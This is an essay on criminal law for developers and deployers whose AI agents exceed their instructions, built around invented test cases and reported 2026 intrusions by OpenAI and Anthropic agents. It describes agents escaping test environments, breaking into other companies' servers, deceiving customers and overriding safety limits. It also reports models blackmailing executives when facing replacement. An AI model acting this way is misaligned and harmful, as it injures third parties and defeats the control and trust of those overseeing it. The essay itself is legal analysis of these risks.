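# Criminal liability for releasing an AI agent known to exceed its instructions

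## What criminal law asks, and three test cases

An AI agent is a software system, built on an AI model, that takes actions by itself to complete a task. It may write and run code, send messages to customers or adjust machinery without anyone approving each step, and it may exceed its instructions along the way. Someone may test, release or use an agent despite having reason to expect this, and the agent may then do something that would be a crime if a person did it. The legal question is which crime, if any, the people and companies behind the agent have committed. *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), by the lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, recounts how this became a practical matter in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic reported intrusions of its own.

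An AI agent cannot stand trial because it is not a legal person, meaning a human being or an entity, such as a company, to which the law gives its own rights and duties. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) starts from the problem that AI systems act with a high degree of independence yet have no legal personality. According to *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, the law reform body for England and Wales, nobody can sue or prosecute an AI system, so a court has to find a person or company to answer for it. Lawmakers could give AI systems legal personality, as they have already done for temples in India and a river in New Zealand. The Law Commission discussed this option, mainly as a way to fill gaps in liability, but warned that developers might use such systems to shield themselves from liability. It also doubted that any AI system of 2025 was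 advanced enough to warrant legal personality.

For now, only the humans and companies involved can be charged, and there may be many of them. *AI Systems and Criminal Liability* (Sachoulidou, 2024) lists those who design, program, train, produce, monitor and operate a system. The two most important roles are the developer, which is the organisation that trains an AI model or builds an AI agent, and the deployer, which is whoever sets an AI agent to work. One company can be both, because a developer that runs an agent internally or in a test is also a deployer.

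### Conduct and fault

Most crimes have two elements. The conduct element (*actus reus*) is the act, omission or result that the definition of the crime requires. The fault element (*mens rea*) is the state of mind or degree of carelessness that must accompany it. Someone who takes a stranger's umbrella, honestly believing it is their own, meets the conduct element of theft but is not guilty of it, because the fault element is missing.

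The conduct element often has several parts. *Components of Federal Criminal Law* (2024), a report by the US Congressional Research Service, divides the killing of a federal official into an act (squeezing the trigger), a circumstance (the victim is a federal official) and a result (the death). The act must be voluntary, which rules out reflexes and movements during sleep. A failure to act can be enough, but only where the law imposes a duty to act. Under US federal law, for example, people with a legal duty to report child abuse commit a crime by failing to report it.

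The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code*, a model statute first produced in 1962 for US states to draw on, defines an act as a bodily movement, and a person as a human being or, where relevant, a corporation or association. An AI agent that copies a database makes no bodily movement and is not a person under the code. The prosecutor must therefore point to something a human being did, such as starting the test, approving the release or switching off a safeguard, or something a human being had a duty to do but didn't, such as stopping the test.

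Fault works the same way. The Law Commission says explicitly that it is the relevant person's knowledge that counts, whatever one might say about the AI system's "knowledge". On US law, Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* similarly says that a corporation's guilt depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees, and that AI does not have intent in the conventional criminal-law sense. An AI agent's logs may show a step-by-step plan for getting round a control. The logs are evidence of what happened, and perhaps of what the agent's operators could have foreseen, but the plan does not count as any human's intention.

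Conduct and fault must also be present at the same time, which the US Supreme Court has called the "concurrence of an evil-meaning mind with an evil-doing hand". If the human conduct in question is the launch of a test, the relevant state of mind is that of the person who launched it, at the time of the launch. Learning about an intrusion a week later cannot make the launch reckless, though it may well affect whether a later decision to keep the AI agent running was reckless.

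### The ladder of fault

The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code divides criminal fault into four levels, from highest to lowest: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Some states have enacted these levels into law, as the New Hampshire General Court did in *General Requirements of Culpability*. Federal criminal law has no uniform definitions of them, but federal courts sometimes look to the code for guidance.

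The Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* (2026) illustrates the levels with a crowded rooftop restaurant after a baseball game. A customer who throws a glass at a fan of the other team, hoping to hit that fan, acts with purpose. A customer who drops a glass on the crowd below, not particularly wanting to hurt anybody but practically certain that it will hit someone, acts with knowledge. A third customer leaves a glass on the ledge, aware of a substantial risk that it will fall and hit someone, and it injures a person in the street after somebody bumps into it. That customer acted with recklessness, which means being aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and taking it anyway. If the customer never thought of the danger but any reasonable person would have, the fault is negligence.

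The reckless customer and the negligent one differ only in what each was aware of. The glass, the ledge and the injury are the same. In most accidents caused by people, a prosecutor has to infer awareness from limited evidence. But a developer that tests its AI agents may have written down what it saw, which is one reason cases of overreach might be easier to prove than other accidents.

A person can be reckless in ignoring a risk that is well short of likely. In the US Supreme Court's *Borden v. United States* (2021), Justice Kagan's plurality opinion gives the example of a motorist who speeds through a crowded area and may be reckless even though the chance of hitting anyone is far below 50%. Ordinary carelessness, however, does not meet even the code's lowest level of fault, negligence. That requires a gross deviation from reasonable care, which is much worse than the lapse that might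 make a company liable for damages in a civil court.

Proof of a higher level of fault satisfies a requirement for a lower one. If a crime's definition does not specify a level of fault, the code makes recklessness the minimum. A single crime may also require different levels for different parts of its definition, so a claim that the defendant "was reckless" is incomplete unless it specifies what the defendant was reckless about.

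Legislatures often require more fault than the code's minimum. According to Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for US practitioners, most ordinary criminal statutes require the defendant to have acted knowingly, meaning aware of the facts that made the conduct criminal. Legislatures can also require less, and a limited class of strict liability offences, generally involving dangerous things such as explosives and toxic substances, needs no fault at all. English law also uses recklessness, which the Law Commission describes as being aware of a risk and unreasonably taking it.

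### Results, conduct and civil claims

Some crimes are defined by their result. Homicide, the standard example, requires the defendant to have caused someone's death, by any means. Other crimes are defined by a particular act. Under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Cohen and colleagues describe, a person commits a crime by intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it, even if no damage results.

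Another provision of the same act mixes the two types. It covers a person who intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation and, as a result, recklessly causes damage. Recklessness is enough for the damage, but the access must be intentional, so a prosecutor cannot secure a conviction by proving only that a company was reckless.

The distinction matters when software comes between a person's decision and the harm. If someone dies, a prosecutor can work back from the death to any human decision that caused it. Unauthorised access, however, is defined by a specific act, which may be one that no human performed. An engineer started a test, but the AI agent entered the server, so to convict the engineer, the prosecutor needs a further rule that attributes the entry to the engineer.

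The victim of such an event may also bring a civil claim, which seeks compensation rather than punishment. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act gives a right to sue to anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation. In England and Wales, a civil claimant has to prove the case on the balance of probabilities, whereas a prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The foresight requirement is also easier to meet in civil negligence. The Law Commission points out that even a very small risk can count as reasonably foreseeable there, although a defendant who took all reasonable precautions would still win. A company can therefore owe damages for what its AI agent did even if no one committed a crime.

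### What counts as overreach

Overreach is an act by an AI agent, in pursuit of its task, that its instructions either did not authorise or expressly forbade. The term does not imply malice. The US law firm Alston & Bird (2026) describes an AI agent that simply pursues its assigned goal by methods beyond its authorised scope, and adds that a human who knowingly broke into another organisation's systems in the same way would be committing a crime.

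The Law Commission reports an experiment in which an AI developer gave 16 advanced models simple business tasks inside a fictitious company, with access to email and sensitive information. The developer then told the models that they faced replacement, or changed the company's objectives to conflict with the models' assigned goals. Some models blackmailed fictional executives or leaked secrets to fictional competitors, even when their instructions expressly forbade it.

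Several similar situations raise different legal questions. One is misuse, as when a user has an AI agent write messages to trick people out of their passwords. The user is using the agent as a tool, and Sachoulidou follows Hayward and Maas in calling such offences crimes "with" AI. The developer's terms may forbid this use, but the agent did what its user wanted, and the intent is the user's. Much the same is true when a deployer orders a crime. If a company tells its AI agent to break into a rival's network and the agent does so, it has not exceeded its instructions.

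Plain malfunction is also different from overreach, in which the unauthorised act helps the AI agent carry out its task. If an agent misplaces a decimal point and overfills a tank, it has done its task badly, and the overfilling does not help it carry out the task.

An outside observer may not be able to tell a malfunction from overreach. The Law Commission imagines a domestic robot that injures an infant while cleaning, for reasons nobody can establish. The robot may have mistaken the child for rubbish, which would be a malfunction. Or it may have calculated that the home would stay cleaner if the child could no longer dirty it, which would be overreach. The injury is the same either way, but the warning signs to look for in the test records are different. Signs of the malfunction would be errors in recognising people, while signs of overreach would be earlier occasions when the robot dealt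 with an obstacle to cleanliness by removing it.

### Three invented cases

The following cases are invented, though BREAK-IN obviously resembles the events of July 2026. In each case, the warning came before the harm.

In the test case BREAK-IN, a laboratory wants to measure how well its new AI agent can attack computer systems. Staff switch off its safeguards for the test and instruct it to attack only the practice targets inside a closed test environment. In earlier runs the agent had left that environment, though it had not entered anybody else's systems. The staff knew this and let testing continue. In a later run the agent gets out again, enters another company's servers and copies data from them. The laboratory is both developer and deployer. The likely charge is unauthorised access, a crime of conduct that nobody at the laboratory wanted or personally carried out.

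In the test case FRAUD, a firm buys an AI agent from a developer and uses it to sell insurance by online chat. The firm sets a monthly sales target and tells the agent to obey the law. The developer's published tests show that the agent occasionally deceives people when doing so helps it reach a goal. To meet the target, the agent falsely tells customers that their policies cover certain losses, and the customers pay. No employee reads the messages before they go out. The Law Commission describes a similar case, in which a company leaves all its communications with investors to an AI system that has learned that false statements sell. FRAUD differs because it involves two companies. The developer knew that the agent sometimes deceived people but was not involved in these sales, while the firm set the target and may or may not have read the tests.

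**Death.** The operator of a chemical plant lets an AI agent run the controls, with instructions to keep production up and never exceed certain pressure limits. In trials, the agent overrode those limits when they slowed production. The operator's managers saw the results and put the agent into service anyway. One night the agent overrides a limit again, a vessel bursts and a worker dies. Homicide is a crime of result, so even if no human touched a valve, it would be enough for a prosecutor to show that a human decision caused the death and that whoever made it had the degree of fault the particular homicide offence requires.

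## The argument that nobody is responsible

Philosophers began to worry about machines that act on their own long before companies sold AI agents. Several of them concluded that such a machine can cause harm for which it would be unfair to hold any human being responsible, a situation they call a responsibility gap. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A machine caused the harm.
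2. The machine cannot be responsible for it.
3. No human being controlled the harmful act or could have foreseen it.
4. Nobody is responsible for an act that they neither controlled nor could have foreseen.
5. Therefore, nobody is responsible for the harm.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one premise. The "neither ... nor" in the fourth premise is important because a developer that knows its AI agent tends to overreach may be able to foresee an act it cannot control.

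### Learning machines and autonomous weapons

In the best-known early version, *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argues that people are responsible for an action only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose among alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine specifies in a manual what it will do, and an operator who follows the manual takes over both control of the machine and responsibility for what it does. Someone who lights a candle is responsible if it burns a house down in normal use, while the manufacturer is responsible if it explodes.

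This handover fails with machines that learn, because nobody can specify exactly what they will do. In a conventional program, the programmer writes every line, so every error is the programmer's. A neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights, which the programmer cannot read and can only probe by testing. Some systems also keep learning by trial and error while in use, so their programmers have to allow mistakes. Matthias imagines an elevator like this that leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The manufacturer could not have predicted the wait, because the elevator had adjusted itself to the traffic in the building.

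Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together and does not ask what any particular crime requires, but two of his footnotes are relevant. In one, he concedes that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the elevators in his example without properly advertising their dangers. In the other, he dismisses statistical predictions, arguing that knowing 97% of elevators run close to their best performance does not help settle who is responsible, because it does not rule out errors. That is doubtful in criminal law, where awareness of a risk can be enough for recklessness and a failure rate measures risk.

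*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies the argument to war. In its example, an aircraft directed by AI deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. The paper considers whether the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine could be held responsible instead.

The programmers may not have been negligent. They may have disclosed that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case responsibility passes to those who send it into battle anyway. And if the weapon learns from experience, Sparrow thinks blaming its programmers would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

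An officer who orders artillery fire accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place, and is responsible if it does. Sparrow allows that the same may be true of an officer who deploys a merely unpredictable weapon, but not of one who deploys a weapon that really chooses its own targets. Punishing the weapon itself would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that people found morally compelling. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but not mature enough to bear responsibility themselves.

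Matthias thought that society could not do without learning machines and would have to find a way to live with the gap. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can answer for each death. But if deploying the weapon is wrong, an officer who understands why and deploys it anyway has done wrong. Sparrow could reply that the officer is to blame for the deployment but not for the massacre. Criminal lawyers would take that reply seriously, since a conviction for taking a risk with a weapon is very different from a conviction for murdering prisoners.

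### Objections to the premises

The claim that the machine caused the harm is usually true, but a person may have caused it too. Abbott and Sarch point out in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that when someone throws a rock and hits another person, the thrower, not the rock, commits battery. People who think nobody is responsible can reply that a rock doesn't choose its path. Mukherjee and Chang describe a user who asks an AI agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates further agents, which copy large amounts of protected material. The user's request was lawful and general, and the agents' own decisions obscure the link between it and the copying.

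Other critics argue that machines can be responsible. The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy, whose view Abbott and Sarch discuss, argues that any entity that meets all the requirements of an offence can be guilty of it, as companies already can. The philosopher Daniel Tigard argues more modestly that holding someone responsible covers several practices, some of which, such as correcting bad behaviour, can sensibly apply to machines. Abbott and Sarch find the theoretical case for punishing AI coherent, but reject the idea because it would require lawmakers to invent a mental element for machines, it might lead to AI systems gradually acquiring rights, and less drastic reforms could achieve much the same. In any case, a machine's guilt would not make its operator innocent, just as an accomplice's guilt does not make a human offender innocent.

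People nevertheless want to punish machines. The legal philosopher John Danaher uses the term "retribution gap" for cases where people want to punish a wrongdoer but nobody deserves the punishment. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* reports that survey participants wanted to punish AI and robots for legal offences, but did not believe that the punishment would deter or deliver retribution. They were also unwilling to grant the machines the assets or physical independence that legal punishment would require. If people want to punish someone and there is no proper target, they may well blame whichever employee was nearest to the machine.

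Most of the dispute concerns human control. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that a commander can control whether a killing takes place by deciding whether to deploy an autonomous weapon, without controlling each of its choices. Sebastian Köhler and co-authors think that everyday ideas of responsibility are robust enough to deal with new technology. Schieman's *The Soldier's Share* similarly argues, against Sparrow, that our moral understanding of war is enough to determine who is to blame when autonomous weapons kill wrongfully. In criminal law, the Max Planck Institute's research project *AI Crime* proposes that only people who carelessly delegate to AI agents or fail to build in a mechanism for complying with the law are eligible for punishment.

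The best reply is that these critics have shifted the user's control from the harmful act to the earlier decision to use the machine. Every user, however careful, has that control, so it cannot by itself show who is guilty. Guilt also depends on what the user knew, or should have known, when deciding to use the machine.

The remaining step in the argument links responsibility to control or foresight. Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer, objects that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised human soldier, when real soldiers misperceive things and act out of anger. Commanders have never fully controlled their troops, yet the law holds them responsible for some of their troops' crimes. Lawyers disagree, however, about whether an AI system can count as a subordinate. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher, 2017) draws on the legal scholar Neha Jain to show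 that criminal law has several such doctrines for people who act through others. Most of these doctrines still require some fault with regard to the crime. Without any such requirement, courts could convict people of harm they could not have expected or prevented, which is hard to reconcile with the principle that only the culpable deserve punishment.

### Crimes with no culpable human

Abbott and Sarch apply the philosophical argument to criminal law. They use the term "Hard AI Crime" for cases in which a machine in effect commits a crime and no identifiable person has acted with criminal fault. A case is hard if a court cannot trace, or "reduce", the machine's conduct to the fault of particular people. They expect that courts can trace it in almost all cases.

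An AI system's unexpected behaviour does not by itself make it hard to hold someone criminally liable. Suppose hackers build an AI system to steal currency, and it unexpectedly shuts down an electrical grid, killing people. US law already has offences that make people liable for unforeseen results of their intentional crimes. Under the felony murder rule, for example, a burglar who startles a homeowner into a fatal heart attack can be guilty of murder. Where no such offence applies, Abbott and Sarch suggest creating one for harm caused through criminal uses of AI.

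They give three reasons why a court might be unable to trace a machine's conduct to a culpable person:

- The police may be unable to identify the wrongdoer, such as the anonymous author of a computer virus.
- So many people may have contributed, or so long ago, that sorting out their contributions is impractical.
- The human failings may be too slight for criminal law to punish, even though together they led to serious harm.

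Abbott and Sarch set aside cases where the wrongdoer is unidentified, because those also arise without AI. Their main example is an automated shopper that buys class materials for new students at Harvard. From online discussions of engineering projects, it learns to order radioactive material and has it shipped to student housing, where students die. The programmers had lawful aims and took reasonable care, and nobody could reasonably have foreseen the purchase. The rule that covers the hackers does not apply here, because there was no underlying crime.

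One response would be to make it a crime to develop any system that foreseeably creates a risk of some serious harm, even if nobody could foresee the particular danger. Abbott and Sarch reject this because every technology carries some risk, and most early developers of the internet would probably have been guilty. They also discuss designating a "Responsible Person" for each AI system, which for a commercial product would by default be its manufacturer or supplier. That person could be guilty of failing in duties set by statute, perhaps without proof of fault.

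Nerantzi and Sartor (2024), in *'Hard AI Crime'*, define the problem more narrowly, using financial trading as their example. In 2010, Navinder Sarao's trading strategy helped to set off a sudden crash in US stock markets. His strategy involved "spoofing", which means placing large orders while intending to cancel them before anyone can accept them. Sarao used software to spoof, but investigators traced its conduct to his choices. Nerantzi and Sartor then imagine an AI trader whose only instruction is to maximise profit. It learns that spoofing is profitable and starts to spoof, although nobody designed it to.

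They define a hard AI crime by four features. The AI agent chooses its own means of reaching the goal. Humans take no part in its decisions. The people behind it neither intended the crime nor could reasonably have foreseen it. And if the offence requires a particular purpose, as market manipulation does, the AI agent must have pursued that purpose. They believe some AI agents can form intentions in this technical sense. However, an AI agent that only maximises its own goal can respond to the prospect of a penalty but not to moral reasons, so, like a young child, it is still unfit for blame.

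Nerantzi and Sartor argue that if neither a human nor the machine is culpable, nobody has escaped a deserved punishment, so the lack of a conviction is not a failure of criminal law. They think the legal system lacks a way to deter AI agents, and they propose a separate system of penalties that an agent would count against an action when choosing what to do. This might discourage a profit-seeking AI trader from spoofing, but it does not help a court decide what to do about a human who foresaw the spoofing.

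### When the danger is known

The automated shopper and the AI trader both surprised their makers. In BREAK-IN, FRAUD and DEATH, earlier tests had revealed the danger, so it is much harder for the people involved to say that nobody could have foreseen what happened.

But they have better grounds for saying that they lacked control, because the plant's managers told the AI agent never to exceed the limits and it exceeded them anyway. If either foresight or control is enough for responsibility, as the fourth premise allows, lacking control does not help them. Matthias, however, requires both knowledge and control. Under his view, a company could reduce its responsibility by releasing AI agents that it controls less well, and its own test results would be evidence in its favour.

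Avoiding this perverse result requires asking what the managers needed to control. A driver who sets out with failing brakes cannot stop at the next junction, but could have left the car at home. Similarly, the managers could not make the AI agent respect the limits that night, but they could have kept it out of service. Their decision to go ahead is easier to condemn because they knew their control might fail. Sparrow similarly concludes that people who send weapons with a known limitation into battle take on responsibility by doing so.

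Sparrow's rule would also shift responsibility in FRAUD from the developer, which disclosed the danger, to the firm that used the AI agent to sell insurance. That seems fair if the firm received a clear warning and could have checked the agent's messages, but less fair if the warning was one line in a long technical document, or if the developer advertised the agent as safe for selling to the public.

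A company can know that an AI agent is unpredictable without knowing what it will do. Nerantzi and Sartor discuss "foreseeable unforeseeability", the idea that people are at fault simply for deploying an unpredictable AI agent. Otherwise they could avoid liability by blaming its autonomy. The counterargument is that the agent's benefits may justify the risk. Canato (2025), in *Collective Risk Allocation and Restorative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, explains that criminal law has traditionally tolerated some of the danger that remains after people have taken all the required precautions. This "permitted risk" is a much better defence for a company that responded to its test results than for one that ignored them.

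Even a specific warning may not be enough for every offence. Sachoulidou reports that the criminal lawyer Susanne Beck doubts whether a general awareness of possible damage can amount to intent. Nerantzi and Sartor likewise insist that foreseeing an abstract possibility differs from intending it. A case such as BREAK-IN can therefore be hard to decide if the offence requires intent, but not if it requires only recklessness.

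### Blame, statutes and proof

People use the term "responsibility gap" for several problems. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish four. In a culpability gap, nobody is legitimately to blame for the harm. A moral accountability gap arises when people can no longer understand or explain to one another what they did with the help of a machine. A public accountability gap arises when officials cannot explain their decisions to citizens. An active responsibility gap arises when the people who design and use AI systems are not sufficiently aware of their duties to prevent harm, or are unable or unmotivated to fulfil them. Only the culpability gap directly concerns who deserves punishment, and better explanations or training might close the other three without anyone being convicted.

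In criminal law, a lack of blame also differs from a lack of a suitable offence or a lack of evidence. Suppose that in DEATH the AI agent had respected every pressure limit in thorough trials, and the operator had installed a sound backup valve that failed for reasons nobody could have discovered. Then there may be nobody to blame, and convicting a manager would be unjust, however much the worker's family wanted it. Sachoulidou argues that when nobody could have predicted the outcome, it is better to accept the gap than to punish someone merely to reduce impunity. The family may still need compensation, but nobody has to be convicted of a crime for them to receive it.

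In BREAK-IN, by contrast, the staff may well deserve blame, and the obstacle to convicting them may be the wording of the offence. A legislature can close this gap in the law by making it an offence to recklessly release an AI agent that breaks into other people's systems, although the new offence could apply only to later conduct.

Sometimes a person has committed an offence but the prosecutor cannot prove it. The managers in DEATH might have deleted the trial results, or a dozen departments might each have approved a small part of the release. Because guilt is hard to prove beyond reasonable doubt, Canato favours relying more on liability outside criminal law and on restorative justice, in which those affected meet to discuss and repair the harm. These may be sensible responses, but the difficulty of proof does not show that nobody was culpable. Stricter duties to keep records might solve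 the problem without changing what counts as a crime. Giannini and Kwik's "negligence failures" are different, because in those cases the law of negligence applies to nobody.

A legal doctrine therefore closes the gap if courts can use it to convict a culpable person (one who is blameworthy by the standards of criminal law) of an offence that fairly names the wrong, but cannot use it to convict a careful person. The gap would stay open if the managers in DEATH were acquitted because they never touched a valve. It would also stay open if the laboratory in BREAK-IN were convicted only of keeping poor test records, because that offence does not name the intrusion into another company's servers. The "Responsible Person" would fail for a different reason if the law required no proof of fault, because the manufacturer of the automated shopper could then be convicted despite having taken every reasonable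 precaution.

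## Foreseeability: what the developer knew, and how specifically

A person's culpability for an AI agent's overreach depends largely on what they expected when they set it to work. A risk is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the same position would have noticed it, even if nobody did. It is foreseen if someone noticed it. Someone may also foresee that harm is practically certain, not just possible. Under the Model Penal Code, these three cases correspond roughly to negligence, recklessness and knowledge.

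In DEATH, the managers saw the trial results, so they foresaw that the AI agent might override a pressure limit. Even if they had never opened the results, the danger would have been foreseeable, because a reasonable manager would have read them. But the managers did not foresee a death as practically certain, which would have required them to believe that an override was bound to burst a vessel while somebody was nearby.

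A prosecutor must prove, after the outcome is known, what people had in mind before the harm. Documents written beforehand are therefore the best evidence, and AI developers produce a lot of them.

### How specific the foresight must be

People can describe the same danger at several levels. Before the last run in BREAK-IN, the laboratory's staff might have expected any of the following:

- The AI agent will break some rule.
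- It will leave the test environment.
- It will enter someone else's computers without permission.
- It will enter this particular company's servers and copy this particular data.

Whether a developer foresaw what an AI agent did depends on how specific the law requires the foresight to be. Almost every developer expects an agent to break some rule eventually, so if that were enough, developers would have foreseen everything their agents ever did. Requiring them to name the victim in advance would mean they hardly ever foresaw anything, since almost nobody can do that.

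Two Victorian cases show when English law applies a person's intention to a harm he did not intend. In *R v Latimer* (1886), a soldier swung a belt at a man and badly injured a woman nearby. The court upheld his conviction because it did not matter which person the belt hit. In *R v Pembliton* (1874), a man threw a stone at people he had been fighting, missed them and broke a window. The court quashed his conviction for damaging the window because he had intended to hurt people, not to break the window, and the jury had not found that he was reckless about breaking it.

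The defendant must foresee the kind of harm that the offence is about, though not who the victim will be. For unauthorised access, that means entry into someone else's computer. For fraud, it means false statements to customers, and knowing that the AI agent sometimes ignores formatting instructions is not enough.

The exact route to the harm matters less. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a civil case, a boy knocked a paraffin lamp into an open manhole that Post Office workers had left unattended, and an explosion burned him badly. Nobody could have foreseen the explosion, but the House of Lords held that burns from a lamp were foreseeable, which was enough. By the same reasoning, a developer gains little by showing that its AI agent used a previously unknown security flaw if the developer expected the agent to find some way into other people's systems.

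The staff in BREAK-IN had seen the AI agent leave the test environment, but they had not seen it enter anyone else's computers. A prosecutor would argue that the second act was only a little beyond the first for a system that the laboratory had instructed to attack computers and had stripped of its safeguards. The defence would reply that it was still a further act, which nobody had seen the agent commit. The real case has the same gap in the evidence.

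### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit software security flaws, in an environment that was supposed to be closed and with some of its usual safeguards off. OpenAI published a technical report on August 26 that lists what happened and what its staff noticed, with dates.

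| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI's staff knew |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | AI agents reached the internet although the rules forbade it | An internal team saw instances of this, and saw an AI agent using an improvised message board |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert about activity inside the research network | Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
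| July 5 | A second alert followed the failure of an internal software service | Responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of the service, and took it offline |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resumed | Staff had blocked the weaknesses they had found |
| July 11–13 | AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI had not yet detected the intrusion |
| July 19–20 | New alerts led to a wider investigation | Staff connected their own AI agents with the intrusion, which Hugging Face had disclosed on July 16 |

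The AI agents executed code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices reconstructing the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents' instructions were to exploit only one specified weakness in a practice target. Their recorded reasoning shows that they classed the attack on Hugging Face as outside their task and went ahead anyway, which makes it a clear case of overreach. For criminal liability, however, the table's right-hand column matters more than anything the agents wrote.

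OpenAI describes the behaviour as unexpected and attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible test tasks, highly persistent models, and messages that drew AI agents away from their goals. It also reports that the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not grasp the significance of the agents' communication in early July. An outside investigator, one of the three people who worked on the METR investigation, called the incident "absolutely wild" in a post titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

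*Hughes* suggests that a developer can foresee a kind of event and still be surprised by how it happens. The scale of the attack may well have surprised the developer, because hundreds of AI agents dividing up work among themselves was new. But the staff who saw forbidden internet access in May knew that AI agents could get out of the closed environment. On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity on an internal service to AI agents under test. Their colleagues investigated on July 5 and found that an intruder had taken control of the same service, and the tests started again two days later.

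That decision is the strongest evidence against OpenAI, because humans made it after the warnings, but it is not conclusive. Between July 5 and July 7, staff had closed the weaknesses they knew of, and the agents got out through a different one. Closing those weaknesses suggests that staff took the warnings seriously, though perhaps not seriously enough if the agents were known for finding new ones. The observations in the table also concern the internet and OpenAI's own network. None shows that anyone at OpenAI had seen an AI agent break into another company before July 11.

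OpenAI's later investigation found that in May, AI agents in training had used Hugging Face users' credentials that had been left exposed on the internet. OpenAI found no evidence connecting the activity of May 26 with the July intrusion. If staff had known about these episodes at the time, they would have had reason to expect both this kind of harm and this particular victim. But the existence of logs does not show that staff knew what was in them. The same investigation found that AI agents had probed their surroundings increasingly often during one of the training runs behind the main model. OpenAI learned this from old records after the attack. Before then, the trend was at most foreseeable, since a reasonable developer might have looked for it.

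Different employees also knew different things. One team saw the internet access in May, on-call responders dealt with the June alert, and others decided to resume testing. METR adds that, according to several OpenAI researchers, the models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May, but this doesn't establish who had noticed by July. Whether a court may combine what different employees knew is a question of company liability. For an individual, such as the person who restarted the tests, only that person's own knowledge counts.

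Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes the record as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". That qualification is fair for the patterns that emerged only from old training records, but less convincing for June 27, when responders connected the activity with a test that was still running.

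### Anthropic's intrusions

Anthropic began checking its own tests two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), says that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, with the earliest incident in April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment. Neither company knew this until late July.

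On these facts, Anthropic did not foresee the intrusions in the way that someone at OpenAI may have. Nobody had seen an AI agent get out, because the way out was unknown. The risk may still have been foreseeable. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every connection before the tests, and watching the logs while they ran, would have helped to reveal the mistake sooner. Misconfigured computers are common enough that a reasonable tester might well look for one before setting an AI agent to attack whatever it finds.

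Some of this may not have been overreach. The instructions did not limit where the models could look for the secret they had to capture, and the models mostly mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. But in four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company's systems and continued its attack. Another model reached the same conclusion and stopped. In its first account, Anthropic treated the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models.

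A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) put more emphasis on the models' behaviour and named two faults in it: interpreting evidence so as to keep a convenient belief, and being willing to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both in system cards, the documents that developers publish about a new model. A prosecutor could use the cards to show that Anthropic knew its models might do harm if they reached the internet, but not that anyone there knew the models could reach it. Someone who reasonably believed that the models could not reach the internet would not have foreseen that they would do harm there.

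Meta has also disclosed that its models hacked real systems during pre-release tests, Axios reported. By August 2026, any developer that followed the news knew the danger. After only two of the disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler told clients in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that two cases do not prove an industry pattern but that the risk is "no longer hypothetical".

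The developers had received a more general warning before July. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. It expected such deployments to become substantially harder to stop in the following months. This is good evidence that the four companies knew AI agents might escape human control, but it does little to show whether they expected those agents to break into someone else's servers.

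From August 26, OpenAI would find it much harder to plead ignorance. It stated in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* that its models can find and exploit weaknesses across several computer systems unless there are sufficient safeguards. The statement cannot prove what anyone knew on July 7, but it would be powerful evidence of what the company knew for a test that began in September.

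### California's complaint

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is a civil claim, and OpenAI can contest its allegations. Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state says OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents.

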